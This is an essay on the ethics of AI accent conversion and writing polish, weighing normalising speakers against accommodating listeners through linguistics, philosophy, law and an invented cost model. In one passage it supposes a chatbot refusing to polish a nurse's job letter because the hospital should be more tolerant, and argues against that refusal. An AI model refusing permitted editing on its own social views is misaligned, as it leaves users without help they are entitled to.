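# Should AI Adapt People to Systems, or Systems to People?

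## What it means to adapt people to systems, or systems to people

A person's accent, dialect or writing style may not match what a listener or reader expects, or what a machine was built to handle. Normalisation changes the person's speech or text to fit. Accommodation changes the listener, reader or system to handle the speech or text as it is. Teachers, employers and engineers have always done some of both, and AI has made both easier. Software can now alter an accent during a live phone call or rewrite a clumsy letter in seconds. It can also be trained to transcribe voices that older software got wrong.

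A customer in Manitoba calls a Canadian telephone company about a bill and reaches an agent in India. The customer twice asks the agent to repeat a reference number, then explains the problem quickly, and the agent misses half of it. Both speak English well. As the linguists Babel and Cardoso point out in *Accentism for profit?* (2026), agents in India or the Philippines may have spoken English since childhood, but in a different variety from the Canadian one.

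### Four places to make the change

One option is to change the speaker. Babel and Cardoso describe call centres that put agents through accent training and have them take Western-sounding names, which leaves all the learning to the agents rather than the customers.

Another option is to leave the agent's speech alone and change what the customer hears. Accent conversion software alters the pronunciation in recorded or live speech while trying to keep the words and the speaker's voice. Telus Digital, the call-centre arm of the Canadian company Telus, uses a product of this kind from Tomato.ai to make agents' accents sound closer to North American. The software encodes the voice, modifies the features that carry pronunciation and turns the result back into audio, according to MobileSyrup's *Telus Digital using AI to mask accents of offshore workers*.

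The same processing can happen on the listener's side, as in the accent conversion launched in March 2026 by Krisp, a Californian company that makes noise-cancelling and transcription software for meetings. It runs on the listener's device, and everyone else on the call hears the speaker unaltered, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Krisp launches listener-side, real-time accent conversion* (2026). The speaker does not have to do anything and may not know their accent is being changed. Krisp says the results are strongest for Indian, Filipino, Latin American, African and Mandarin Chinese accents. The following week it released a call-centre version that changes the customer's accent for the agent, which is less familiar than changing the agent's accent for the customer.

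The remaining option is for the listener to adapt. Babel and Cardoso observe that people find a spouse or an old friend easy to understand, whatever their accent, because they have had so much practice with the voice, and practice with an accent helps in the same way. If the listener is a machine, developers can similarly improve its speech recognition (software that turns speech into text) by training it on a wider range of speakers.

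Accent training and outgoing conversion are clearly normalisation, while practice and better recognition are accommodation. Listener-side conversion is harder to classify, but it is probably best understood as normalisation that the listener carries out. As in accommodation, the receiving side bears the burden and the speaker's voice is sent unchanged, but the listener hears normalised speech. A customer who uses such a filter on every call never hears the Indian accent, and so gets none of the practice that would make the filter unnecessary.

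In writing, adaptation can happen in the same four places. A student with English as a second language can take a composition course. The student can also run an essay through writing polish, which is AI editing that changes the grammar, wording or tone of a person's text. A reader can use software to rephrase the essay when it arrives. Or the reader can get used to the student's English, and a grading program can be trained to score it fairly.

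### Accents, dialects and standards

An accent is a particular group's way of pronouncing a language. A dialect also differs in grammar and vocabulary. Accent conversion software changes only pronunciation, so an Indian agent who asks a customer to "do the needful" will still use that phrase after conversion, but will sound like someone from Ohio. Babel and Cardoso report that agents have noticed customers turning hostile when the words and accent don't match and the accent seems fake.

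Linguists hold that everyone has an accent, because every speaker learned to pronounce words from some group of people, in some place, and sounds like them. A person who seems to have no accent has the one that the listener is used to. In the same essay, Babel and Cardoso add that how strong an accent seems to a listener is a poor guide to how well that listener can understand it. A complaint about a "heavy" accent may therefore reflect real difficulty understanding the speaker, or only the fact that the speaker sounds foreign.

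A standard variety is the form of a language that schools, employers and publishers treat as correct, such as standard American English. It is a social choice, meaning that it did not become the standard because of its sounds or grammar. The prestigious pronunciation of *car* drops the *r* in England but keeps it in the United States, where New Yorkers who drop it have long heard that they sound uneducated. "I don't know nothing" is a mistake in standard English, but standard Spanish requires a double negative in the equivalent sentence. The standard usually descends from the speech of whoever had money and influence when the dictionaries and schoolbooks were written.

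Standards are still useful, because a shared one lets two strangers sign the same contract. But what counts as "more standard" always depends on place, as vendors of accent software know well. Krisp, for example, added a British English output aimed at offshore call centres with callers in the United Kingdom, according to CXM's *Krisp Expands Accent Conversion to British English, Targeting UK-Facing Offshore Operations*. The same agent could sound American to one caller and British to the next, and both versions would count as "clearer".

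Homogenisation, a fall in the differences between people's speech, writing or ideas, is a different kind of effect because it can only be measured across a group. If ten thousand job applicants have a chatbot smooth their cover letters and the letters come out alike, that is homogenisation, though no single letter would show it. Each applicant may still have been right to want the edit.

### Who changes, who decides, who benefits

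Arguments about accent software tend to treat who changes, who decides, and who benefits as one question. Who changes is a question about mechanics, which the four places above cover. Who decides is a question about power. Who benefits is mostly a question of fact, though people often base their answer on their view of the other two.

| Case | Who or what changes | Who decides | Who stands to gain |
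|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer pays for pronunciation lessons | The engineer | The engineer | The engineer, and colleagues who follow more easily |
| A call centre installs accent conversion | The agent's outgoing sound | The employer | Employer, customer and agent, in disputed shares |
| A call centre converts customers' accents for its agents | The sound the agent hears | The employer, using the vendor's settings | The agent, and the customer if the call goes faster |
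| A manager gets used to a new colleague's accent | The manager | The manager | Both of them |
| A bank improves its speech recognition | The system | The bank | Callers whom the old system misheard |

In the Canadian dispute over Telus's use of accent-altering software, the two sides point to different effects. Telus Digital told the Canadian HR Reporter, in *'The goal is not to erase accents'*, that the software helps both customers and employees, and that agents spend less time repeating themselves. A director of the union Unifor told a parliamentary committee on 30 April 2026 that one of the three big telecoms companies was masking offshore agents' accents, which changed who customers thought they were talking to. An academic interviewed by Global News feared for Canadian jobs. These claims do not contradict one another, because the same software can make an agent's day in India easier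 and help an employer move work out of Canada.

Cases also differ in who decides on the change. Sometimes the person asks for it, as when a job applicant pastes a letter into a chatbot and tells it to make the English sound native. Sometimes an employer imposes it, as when a call centre routes every agent's voice through a converter. And sometimes a product makes the change by default, and the person whose words it alters has no part in the decision. A phone keyboard does this in a small way when it keeps replacing a dialect word with a standard one.

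Krisp's software converts customers' accents for the call center agents who hear them. It needs no accent selection or configuration, according to Smart Customer Service's *Krisp Brings Customer Accent Conversion to Call Centers*. Fisher (2026), in *Krisp Launches Customer Accent Conversion for Global Contact Centers*, notes that only the agent's side of the audio changes, so the customer would have no way to notice. How much this matters is debatable, since the customer loses nothing obvious, but it is hard to say the customer chose the conversion.

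The boundaries are less clear in practice. An employer may leave the software optional but rank agents by how quickly they finish calls. An agent who then switches it on has in a sense asked for the software, but under pressure from the ranking.

### "Man Conforms", and a reply

The choice is much older than accent software. Chicago's 1933 world's fair, the Century of Progress Exposition, had the motto "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms". According to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Century of Progress Exposition*, the fair's chairman, the oil tycoon Rufus Dawes, wanted scientists to supply a philosophy for the event, and in return they got a separate Hall of Science, from which the motto came. That account calls the motto unofficial, while *World's Fairs 1933-1939* places it in the official guidebook, and the Chicago Public Library gives the ending as "Man Adapts".

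The organisers meant the motto to be optimistic. It was the middle of the Depression, and they wanted visitors to believe that research and industry would bring back prosperity. According to the publisher's description of Ganz's history, *The 1933 Chicago World's Fair*, those who challenged the motto included the fan dancer Sally Rand, African Americans and groups of working women.

Sixty years later, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman reversed it to "People Propose, Science Studies, Technology Conforms". He published his version in the 1993 book *Things That Make Us Smart* and repeated it on a web page, *Human Centered Design*, as a "person-centered motto for the 21st century". Software designers largely came to agree that they should study users first and then shape the tool to fit them.

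Norman later complicated this point in a 2005 column for the magazine *Interactions*, "Human-Centered Design Considered Harmful", arguing that many of the most successful devices in history made people adapt to them. People eat by the clock, spend years learning to write, and play violins that can injure them. They put up with this when a tool suits the activity and they can see why its makers built it that way. Norman also warned that the more closely a designer tailors something to one group, the worse it may suit everyone else, which is a drawback of adapting systems to people whenever a system cannot adjust to each user.

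The column caused an uproar. In a follow-up, *HCD harmful?*, Norman denied having renounced anything and said the aim was still products that fit human needs. The two positions seem consistent enough, because a tool can serve a person's needs and still take effort to learn. One of the column's examples was an alphabet for pocket computers, which users had to learn.

### Newton and Graffiti

Apple's Newton, a handheld computer released in 1993, had no keyboard. Owners wrote on the screen in their own handwriting, and the software tried to convert it to type. This approach adapted the system to people, but at first it worked badly enough to become a joke. O'Reilly's *Typing Without a Keyboard* describes a *Doonesbury* comic strip in which a man writes "Does this work?" and the machine returns "Egg freckles?".

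Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, thought the whole industry had the wrong goal. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Jeff Hawkins* (2007), he recalled that everyone was measuring "walk-up accuracy", meaning how well a device could read a stranger's writing. He considered that goal impossible, and pointed out that people happily spend months learning to type. He had also written a handwriting recogniser that worked best on his own handwriting, which suggested telling people how to write. In *From the Desk to the Palm*, a chapter of Bill Moggridge's book *Designing Interactions*, Hawkins explains that the resulting alphabet, Graffiti, began with the way he wrote his own capitals.

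Graffiti gives each letter a single stroke, so lifting the pen marks the end of the letter. Ordinary printing is harder for software partly because many letters take several strokes. An *l* becomes a *t* when the writer crosses it, so the program has to infer whether the writer has finished. All but a few of Graffiti's strokes resemble normal letters.

MacKenzie and Zhang (1997), in *The Immediate Usability of Graffiti*, found that people could learn most of the strokes in minutes and still remember them a week later. They gave 25 staff and students at a Canadian university, none of whom had used a pen computer, one minute with a chart of the strokes and then had them write the alphabet five times from memory. The software recognised 86 per cent of the letters, after weighting for how common each letter is in English. After five minutes of free practice the figure was 97 per cent, and it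 was still 97 a week later, with no practice in between. Some letters were harder, such as *V*, which rose from 36 per cent to 92 and then fell to 81 over the week. The test covered only capital letters in alphabetical order, with no punctuation, so it is weak evidence of how well people would write a real note.

Hawkins did not think Graffiti was the reason Palm's pocket computer, the Pilot, succeeded in 1996 where the Newton had not, though it is often remembered that way. The Pilot was meant to fit a shirt pocket, cost under $300, respond instantly and synchronise easily with a desktop computer, and about half the company wanted a keyboard instead of Graffiti. Graffiti's earlier release on other companies' handhelds is close to a natural test. Palm Computing (1994) announced it as a $79 add-on, with a Newton version to follow. Hawkins said users liked it, but it did not make those handhelds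 succeed, and too few people owned them for Graffiti to make a business.

The Newton's failure is weak evidence against adapting systems to people, which was a poor choice in 1993 because the technology was not ready. The Computer History Museum notes that the first pen computers were big, expensive and slow, as well as bad at recognising handwriting. Apple shipped a much better recogniser for printed letters in December 1995, and tablets now routinely read ordinary handwriting.

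Graffiti does show that people will willingly adapt to a machine when the learning is short and the reward is immediate. Adapting an accent is very different. A Graffiti user changed a few pen strokes for one device and wrote normally everywhere else, and nobody thought less of the user's ordinary handwriting. The same person bought the device, did the learning and got the benefit, so the three questions had one answer, whereas they have several on the call between India and Manitoba.

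One part of Hawkins's reasoning does apply here. He wanted people to know why a letter came out wrong and be able to fix it on the next try. When a converter garbles an agent's word on the way to the customer, the agent may not hear the mistake.

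## The ethical arguments for changing the person and for changing the system

Learning Graffiti raised no question of justice, but changing an accent or dialect does, because listeners often think less of people for how they speak. Anyone who favours normalisation has to say why a person should change to suit a norm that may be unfair, and supporters of accommodation still have to say what that person should do in the meantime.

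### A person's own choice

Suppose a nurse from Kerala asks a chatbot to make her application letter to a hospital in Leeds sound as if a native speaker wrote it. The simplest reason to help is that the letter is hers. She will live with the result, and she knows better than the chatbot's makers what she wants from the job and what she would give up by making the change. Actors and newsreaders alter their speech for work all the time, and hardly anyone asks them to justify it. If the chatbot refuses because the hospital ought to be more tolerant, she may lose the interview without the hospital being any worse off.

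There is also the matter of timing. Recruiters may become more tolerant over the next twenty years, but the application closes on Friday.

Helping the nurse polish a letter does not stop anyone from retraining the recruiters. One could object that the same case for helping will apply to each year's applicants, so the hospital never has to change. But helping applicants conflicts with reforming the hospital only if polished letters take away the hospital's reason to reform, which is an empirical question.

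The argument from respect for choice applies only to people who chose the change. It supports helping the nurse, but it does little to justify a call centre putting every agent's voice through a converter, since the agents did not ask for it. The employer needs another argument, such as that the agents are better off.

### Delpit and the codes of power

The American educator Lisa Delpit made the best-known case for teaching the standard variety to people who did not grow up with it. *Lisa Delpit on Power and Pedagogy*, an extract from her 1988 essay "The Silenced Dialogue", describes a "culture of power" in schools and workplaces, where the rules about how to talk, write, dress and interact are those of the people who already have power. People who grew up with these rules are the least likely to notice them. Middle-class children learn them at home, and other children do better if someone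 tells them the rules outright.

Delpit compares two reading programmes. One of the first lessons in a progressive programme introduced the letters *m* and *e*, the sound of each, how to write them, and how to blend them into *me*. Distar, a scripted programme, spread the same material over about forty lessons. Delpit thought Distar's pace would bore most children. But the progressive lesson worked only for children who already knew most of the material, and the rest would be labelled "remedial" before anyone had taught them anything.

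A writing teacher can do similar harm out of respect for students' own voices. Delpit describes a Black doctoral student whose teacher had the class edit one another's papers instead of explaining formal structure. He was furious because he already knew how to express himself and had come to learn the formal language.

Delpit wanted children to keep the speech they used at home. She wanted students to learn the codes, and to learn that the codes are arbitrary and reflect who has power. She also wanted Black parents and teachers to have a say in how the codes were taught. The Nation's *An Interview With Lisa Delpit on Educating 'Other People's Children'* describes the method as teaching Standard English almost like a foreign language. In Rethinking Schools' *Multiplication Is for White People*, Delpit describes punctuation and the five-paragraph essay as conventions of middle-class society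 that all children nevertheless need to know.

Using a chatbot to polish writing only partly fits this argument. Delpit wanted students to know the code themselves. A chatbot that returns a finished letter doesn't teach the nurse the rules, so she will need it again for the next letter, and she won't have it at her interview. A tool that explained each change and separated grammatical errors from local preferences would come much closer to what Delpit wanted.

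### Van Parijs on the fairness of a shared language

In *Linguistic Justice for Europe and for the World* (2011), the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs welcomes the spread of English as a common language because people struggling for greater justice across borders need a cheap way to communicate. A Polish and a Portuguese trade unionist can hardly organise against the same employer if they cannot talk to each other.

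Part of his explanation for the spread of English is a habit he calls "maxi-min" language use. In a mixed group, people tend to choose the language that the least competent person present knows best, to avoid leaving anyone out. That language is often English, which gives more people a reason to learn it, and as more people learn it, groups choose it more often. Much of the pressure to conform therefore comes from people trying to be considerate.

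Van Parijs does not think this makes the result fair. In *Linguistic Justice*, a later essay, he separates three kinds of linguistic justice: fair cooperation, equal opportunity and parity of esteem. Fair cooperation concerns how the cost of a common language is shared. Native English speakers already know the language, while everyone else spends years learning it. In *Tackling the Anglophones' free ride*, Van Parijs proposes that each group's share of the cost should be proportional to its benefit. As an invented example, suppose two groups each gain 60 from a shared language, and learning it costs one group 40 and the other nothing. Each should bear 20, so the native speakers owe the learners 20.

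Parity of esteem concerns respect. Van Parijs (2015), in *Lingua franca and linguistic territoriality*, summed up his book in two recommendations: governments should spread competence in English widely, and each language community should be free to impose its own language in public life and schooling within some territory. The territorial rule also requires newcomers to adapt to the local language wherever they settle.

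Some sociolinguists doubt that spreading English will equalise people's chances in the job market, because employers could then rank applicants by how native their English sounds. In *Linguistic Injustice for the Sake of Greater Social Justice*, Van Parijs (2020) accepts that some unfairness will remain if we pursue social justice in all its dimensions. He thinks that linguistic injustice generally matters less than material injustice.

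His argument supports less normalisation than it might seem to. A common language requires that people understand one another, which is possible with either an Indian or a Yorkshire accent, so his argument doesn't oblige the nurse to sound as if she grew up in Leeds. If native speakers owe something for their free ride, learning to understand other people's English would be a sensible contribution.

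### Who carries the burden of being understood

The linguist Rosina Lippi-Green made that obligation central in *English with an Accent* (1997). She called the work of making a conversation succeed the "communicative burden" and argued that speaker and listener share it. *Language subordination*, a chapter in a later edition of the book, illustrates the idea with textbooks, where communication can fail if either author or reader neglects their part. Authors must choose clear words and supply evidence. Readers must pay attention and not start out certain that the authors are wrong.

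According to the chapter, speakers of the dominant variety often refuse their share of the work of communicating when they hear an accent they consider incorrect. Two people of equal status who have trouble understanding each other will usually try harder. But a person with higher status can say "I can't understand you" and leave all the work to the other, and may really mean "You can't make me understand you."

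The chapter cites the linguist Stephanie Lindemann, who studied interactions between native English speakers and Korean students. When the native speaker felt neutral or positive about the Korean speaker, communication succeeded every time. When the native speaker's attitude was negative, a third of the attempts failed, and the participants rated even the successful ones as failures. Lindemann could not assign attitudes at random, so some of the native speakers may have disliked the accent because they had struggled with it before. But that earlier difficulty would not explain why they misjudged conversations that had gone well.

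Researchers can add to the imbalance themselves. Wood and Baese-Berk, linguists at the University of Oregon, question whether the category "non-native" is useful in studies of unfamiliar speech. They want to shift the burden from the language learner to the listener, who often has more power.

A practical objection is that a call-centre agent may talk to fifty customers in a day, and changing one agent seems easier than changing fifty customers. This is a good reason to write safety notices in plain words instead of hoping for patient readers, and in an emergency call, whoever can clear up a misunderstanding fastest should do so. But the fifty customers will also hear many agents over the years, and listeners improve with practice. The agent may seem easier to change mainly because an employer can give orders to the agent but not to the customers.

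Disability activists had already reached a similar position about buildings. In 1976 a British group, the Union of the Physically Impaired Against Segregation, distinguished impairment, such as legs that do not work, from disability, which the group said society imposes through the way it arranges things. The sociologist Mike Oliver later named this the social model of disability. A wheelchair user who cannot enter a library has an impairment, but the steps keep them out. Similarly, if a bank's telephone system mishears a caller from Glasgow, a supporter of the social model would blame the speech recognition, not the caller. The comparison is imperfect because a Glasgow accent is not an impairment, but that difference strengthens the case for fixing the system.

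Tom Shakespeare, a disabled sociologist, objects that no environment can suit everyone. Wheelchair users need dropped kerbs, but blind pedestrians use kerbs to tell where the road begins. Norman makes much the same point when he warns against tailoring tools too closely to one group. This objection applies less to software than to pavements, because a single speech recogniser can in principle handle callers from both Glasgow and Lagos. It applies more to human listeners, who can only get used to so many accents at once. The social model also doesn't rule out personal aids. Someone can want both a wheelchair and a ramp, and the nurse can want both a polished letter and a more tolerant hospital.

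### Yoshino on covering

The legal scholar Kenji Yoshino focuses on the demand that people change in *Covering* (2002), which distinguishes three ways members of a stigmatised group can assimilate. Conversion means changing the trait, and passing means hiding it. Covering, a term from the sociologist Erving Goffman, means admitting to the trait but playing it down so that others can ignore it. A lesbian who is open about her orientation but never holds her partner's hand at work is covering. Yoshino argues that enforced covering is the form of discrimination to which racial minorities and women are now most vulnerable.

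American discrimination law gives little help, because courts tend to protect traits that people cannot change and to expect people to blend in by changing the traits they can. In 1981 a court allowed American Airlines to forbid an employee, Renee Rogers, from wearing cornrows, and described a hairstyle as relatively unimportant. Yoshino remarks that Rogers could have asked why the airline cared so much if hair was so trivial.

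Language is a harder case for the courts. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), a prosecutor had removed two Latino jurors, saying they might not defer to the official translation of Spanish testimony. The Supreme Court allowed the removals, but the justices in the majority disagreed about whether language could count as race. Justice Kennedy, writing for four of them, thought that for some groups proficiency in a language might be treated as a surrogate for race, as skin color is. Justice O'Connor thought that language was not race, even when the two were closely linked.

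Goffman and Yoshino also point out that the same act can be passing or covering, depending on what the audience knows. When accent conversion makes an agent in Manila sound American, the agent is passing with a customer who believes the call centre is in Ohio, and covering with a customer who knows it is in Manila.

Yoshino accepts that assimilation is often good, as when schools teach illiterate children to read and write, or when the criminal law pushes would-be criminals to behave like everyone else. He rejects the presumption that it is always good, and thinks each demand to assimilate should be examined separately. In Hyphen's *Yoshino Battles the Pink Elephants* (2006), he adds that whoever makes the demand should have to justify it. His example is a 2004 ruling that let Congress require states to build ramps to their courthouses. By his account, the Court relied on the right of all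 Americans to reach the courts, not on a special right for people with disabilities. An airport could easily justify requiring standard phrases over the radio, but a company would find it harder to justify asking its agents to sound American because some customers prefer it.

Yoshino thinks the most serious objection is that talk of covering assumes a real self underneath. He describes a gay professional who behaved conventionally and resented the suggestion that he was concealing something flamboyant. Yoshino replies that courts do more damage when they ignore the link between groups and their customs, as when they say that language has nothing to do with race. He concedes that this reply does not remove the worry. The objection matters for speech because many people with Indian parents speak standard British English at home and at work and are not covering anything.

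### Flores and Rosa on what listeners hear

Delpit assumed that students who learn the standard variety will get a better hearing. Flores and Rosa (2015) question this in *Undoing Appropriateness*, arguing that many listeners hear certain racial groups as deficient speakers, whatever those speakers say. They call the beliefs behind this "raciolinguistic ideologies".

One of their examples comes from the linguist H. Samy Alim's research at a mostly African American high school. A teacher there told him that one of her few goals for the year was to stop students from saying "he was" and "she was", which are both standard English. Alim suggested that she meant "they was", a feature of African American English. She agreed, but then went back to complaining about "she was".

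Another example is Estela, a Mexican American doctoral student in Spanish literature who had spoken Spanish all her life. Her professors mostly thought her written work was competent, but they ranked her Spanish below that of English speakers who had learned it as a second language. When researchers pressed them for the reason, they could give few details.

Institutions can make the same kind of judgment. Tamara, a student born in the Bronx, gave an entire research interview in English and explained how she chose between English and Spanish to suit whoever she was talking to. Her school still classed her as an English learner because she kept failing the state's proficiency exam. Flores and Rosa count the exam itself as a kind of listener. *Language subordination* reports that men and women use creaky voice about equally in American English, but mostly women get complaints about it. It also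 reports that teachers have given identical coursework lower grades when the name on it suggested a child from outside the dominant group.

If listeners hear deficiency anyway, teaching the codes of power leaves the real problem in place. It also encourages the idea that people who are still excluded did not learn the codes well enough. Flores and Rosa want schools to examine the listener instead. They do not tell anyone to avoid standard English, and they set aside whether individuals should use it to cope.

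That makes the disagreement with Delpit smaller than it appears. Delpit was asking what would help a particular child, while Flores and Rosa are asking what would end the hierarchy. A few cases can show that standard speech does not guarantee a fair hearing, but they cannot show how often it helps. Suppose it raised a Black applicant's chance of getting a job from 10 per cent to 20, while a white applicant with the same speech had a 40 per cent chance. The lessons would then be worth having, as Delpit argues, even though the hierarchy would remain intact, as Flores and Rosa argue.

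Rosa and Flores (2023) later applied their argument to accent software in *Rethinking Language Barriers & Social Justice from a Raciolinguistic Perspective*. They discuss an app, described by CNN in 2021, that could make a worker in the Philippines sound more like someone from Kansas. They object that such software treats discrimination as a mismatch between individuals, to be fixed one speaker at a time. They compare it to *Pygmalion*, in which a professor retrains the accent of Eliza Doolittle, a London flower seller. Her new accent does not free her from stigma, because people now notice her gestures and her use of the word "bloody". Call-centre agents have had a similar experience when their accent was converted but not their Indian turns of phrase.

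Still, their argument is probably weakest for telephone calls. Customers who cannot see the agent have little but the voice to judge by, so software that removes the accent may also remove what triggers the prejudice. This could bring the agent real relief, though it would end if the customer asked where the call centre was. Researchers on a UCLA Initiative to Study Hate project about Sanas, a company that sells such software, worry that automated voice assimilation could replace empathy as the default response to bias.

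### Requests shaped by unfair norms

The nurse asked for the change herself, but some critics would reply that she wants to sound native only because society punishes people who don't, and that her request therefore deserves less respect. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, meaning one that a person formed because unfair conditions left few better options.

The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster introduced the idea in *Sour Grapes* (1983), though with a narrower meaning. In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. Elster was concerned with people whose preferences change in this way without their noticing, so that they stop wanting what they cannot get. He contrasted this with deliberately learning to be content with what one has, which he thought compatible with autonomy.

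By Elster's test, the nurse is not like the fox, because she still wants the job and is using the most convenient means of getting it. She could make the same request while believing that the hospital's taste in prose is ridiculous. The comparison better fits someone who, after years of correction, sincerely says that she never wanted to use her own accent at work. It also better fits someone who has failed to master standard English and concludes that it was never worth having. Elster's idea can therefore cast doubt on a refusal to conform as easily as on a wish to conform.

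Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about development work, gave a more demanding account in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She is concerned with preferences that damage a person's basic flourishing, that formed under bad conditions, and that the person would probably revise under better ones. A woman who thinks she deserves less food than her husband may have a preference of this kind. Khader argues that such people can still choose, and that often they are reasonably giving up one good to protect another. Aid workers who suspect an adaptive preference should therefore talk with the person and offer better options, not decide for them.

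Most requests for a more standard accent or letter would not meet Khader's conditions, because sounding standard at work does not by itself damage anyone's basic flourishing. Some requests might meet them. A parent who stops speaking to a child in the only language the parent speaks well, for fear of passing on an accent, gives up much more than someone who changes how they sound at work.

The idea is dangerous because critics can easily use it to dismiss people. IAI's *Can plastic surgery make you more authentic?* describes the common view that women who have cosmetic surgery are "cultural dopes", deluded by patriarchal norms. Critics seldom say this of an executive who hires a voice coach, although the executive is also responding to what audiences reward. Requiring only poor or foreign people to prove that their wishes are their own would add to the unequal demands they already face.

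The idea is more useful for judging institutions. If an employer reports that 90 per cent of its agents like accent conversion, the agents may like it because it spares them abuse from customers. That is a good reason to let them keep using it, but their approval is weak evidence that the arrangement is fair.

### Little on surgeons and suspect norms

Even if the nurse's request is entirely her own, whether the helper acts rightly is a separate question. The philosopher Margaret Olivia Little discussed it in a 1998 essay on cosmetic surgery. According to Amadio (2010), in *Are Cosmetic Surgeons Complicit in Promoting Suspect Norms of Beauty?*, Little thought surgeons had a duty to relieve the patient's suffering, whatever caused it, and a duty to deal with the norms that caused it, and that these duties can conflict.

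Little calls a norm suspect when its content is "steeped in injustice". Surgery to make Black patients look white serves a suspect norm, because the value people attach to whiteness comes from a history of oppression. Amadio contrasts this with a man who wants his protruding ears pinned back, who may also be giving in to social pressure, but not to pressure that targets a historically stigmatised group. In language, a publisher's preference for "colour" over "color" is about as innocent as the norm against protruding ears, while a customer's preference for an American accent over an Indian one is much closer to Little's case. Many of the edits in a polished letter fall somewhere between the two.

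Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong by helping it along, even while helping the person it is done to. On Little's account, anyone who "endorses, promotes, or unduly benefits from" suspect norms is complicit. A surgeon with kind motives can be complicit even if the operation succeeds and the patient is delighted, because the operation may still strengthen the norm that led her to seek it.

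Little concludes that surgeons may operate in occasional cases where there seems to be no other way out of real suffering. But surgeons who do so should not suggest or promote such surgery, and they should help patients explore alternatives and speak out against the pressures those patients face.

Amadio, then a medical student, found the last requirement unrealistic because surgeons would have to campaign against their own business. He suggested that they could promote acceptance of a wider range of normal looks without turning patients away. He also reports a reply by Ravelingien and colleagues, who argue that if patients are autonomous, they and their doctors share responsibility for complicity. That seems right for a wealthy patient with many choices, but it would be harsh to say to a call-centre agent.

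Helpers can also influence what people consider normal. Stahl and Vercler (2018) note in *What Should Be the Surgeon's Role in Defining "Normal" Genital Appearance?* that surgeons have historically helped define normal and abnormal anatomy, and that some now post videos of cosmetic genital operations on social media. A company that advertises its accent software as making agents sound "clear" or "neutral" does something similar, since it tells customers that the agents' original voices were neither.

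Little's conditions apply fairly well to such a company. It could avoid marketing an accent as a defect, give each agent control over the software, and sell or support listener training as an alternative. Her phrase about undue benefit is the most awkward for the industry, because a vendor of accent conversion earns more the longer customers remain intolerant. A surgeon who turned away every patient with a suspect request might still have plenty of work.

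### An illustrative calculation

How far a helper strengthens an unfair norm depends on how one person's conforming affects everyone else. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that everyone in a large group has the same stigmatised accent and can mask it. Let *m* be the share who mask it, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody).

- Staying unmasked costs a person 3 + 2*m*, in lost jobs, rude customers and so on.
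- Masking costs a person 2 + 2*m*, including the effort and the unpleasantness of hiding one's voice.

Both harms increase with *m* because, as more people mask, listeners get less practice with the accent and come to expect the standard one. This makes things worse for people who stay unmasked and for masked people who slip.

Masking reduces each person's burden by 1, whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, *m* reaches 1 and each person's burden is 2 + 2 = 4, whereas it would have been 3 if nobody had masked. Game theorists call this a many-person prisoner's dilemma because each person makes the best available choice, yet everyone ends up worse off.

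The harm is hard for any one person to see. In a group of 1,000, one more person masking raises *m* by 0.001 and everyone's burden by 0.002, which adds up to 2 across the group, while that person saves 1. But refusing alone does not help much, since someone who refuses while everyone else masks bears a burden of 5 instead of 4 and spares each of the others only 0.002.

Writers on beauty have described similar effects. The philosopher Heather Widdows argues that ethicists have neglected how beauty practices harm people who don't take part in them, and wants beauty to be treated as a public health issue, as smoking is. Heyes, another philosopher, quotes Virginia Blum's remark that once cosmetic surgery is common, women have to respond to it even if they refuse it.

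The result depends entirely on the 2 in 2*m*, which is the harm that one person's masking does to the group as a whole. If we replace it with *k*, each person's burden is 3 + *km* if they stay unmasked and 2 + *km* if they mask, so masking still reduces it by 1.

| Effect of masking on others | *k* | Cost to each if nobody masks | Cost to each if everybody masks | Cost to a lone holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
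| Strong harm | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Harm that cancels the gain | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| No effect | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Less prejudice | −1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

If masking leaves others unharmed, everyone should mask, and the group's burden falls from 3 to 2. If masking reduces prejudice, the burden falls to 1, and even people who refuse to mask benefit. Masking could reduce prejudice if people who mask their accents get promoted and then hire others who don't. Delpit hoped for something similar and, according to the abstract of the 1988 essay, saw teaching the rules of power as a first step toward a more just society.

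The average burden across the group is 3 + (*k* − 1)*m*, so masking makes the group worse off on average only when *k* is above 1. When *k* is between 0 and 1, masking lowers the average burden but raises it for people who don't mask. With *k* at 0.5, for example, universal masking lowers the burden from 3 to 2.5 for each person who masks, but raises it to 3.5 for someone whose voice the software cannot convert.

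Part of the dispute is therefore empirical. Someone who believes accent conversion entrenches prejudice may have the same values as someone who believes it spares agents needless abuse, but disagree about *k*. They may also disagree about the saving of 1, which Flores and Rosa would expect to be smaller for speakers whom listeners judge by race. No measurement would settle the other disagreements. A person who thinks it wrong in itself for an employer to demand a different voice will still think so if *k* is −1, and a person who puts the nurse's choice first will help her even if *k* is 2.

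Accommodation lowers a different number, the 3. Suppose that, with *k* still at 2, better speech recognition and more practised listeners reduce the burden of staying unmasked from 3 + 2*m* to 1.5 + 2*m*, while the burden of masking stays at 2 + 2*m*. Masking would then leave each person 0.5 worse off instead of 1 better off. People would have no reason to mask, and if everyone stopped, each person's burden would be 1.5.

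## Audits of how AI systems treat accents and dialects

The illustrative calculation used an invented number, 3, for the disadvantage of staying unmasked. Part of the real disadvantage comes from machines that handle some people's speech and writing worse than others', and researchers can measure that part with an audit. They keep the content the same, vary the accent or dialect, and compare the output.

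Researchers used audits to study how people treat accents and dialects before they applied the method to AI systems. In the late 1990s, researchers phoned American landlords about advertised flats, speaking Standard American English in some calls and African American English or Chicano English in others. The sociologists Douglas Massey and Garvey Lundy ran similar audits a few years later. Chowdhury Abdullah, a computer scientist who has adapted the method to AI, told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that callers who sounded Black got fewer viewings and less information, often before anyone had asked about their income.

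One way to control for content is to have everyone read the same paragraph, as volunteers did for the Speech Accent Archive, one of the collections that Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used in *Connecting the Dots*. If software transcribes an American's reading well and a Korean's badly, the wording can't be the reason. But the speakers also use the paragraph's standard grammar, so the archive can reveal problems with accents but not with dialects. To study dialects, researchers have to use natural conversation, where everyone says different things, or write matched versions of a sentence and hope that only the dialect differs.

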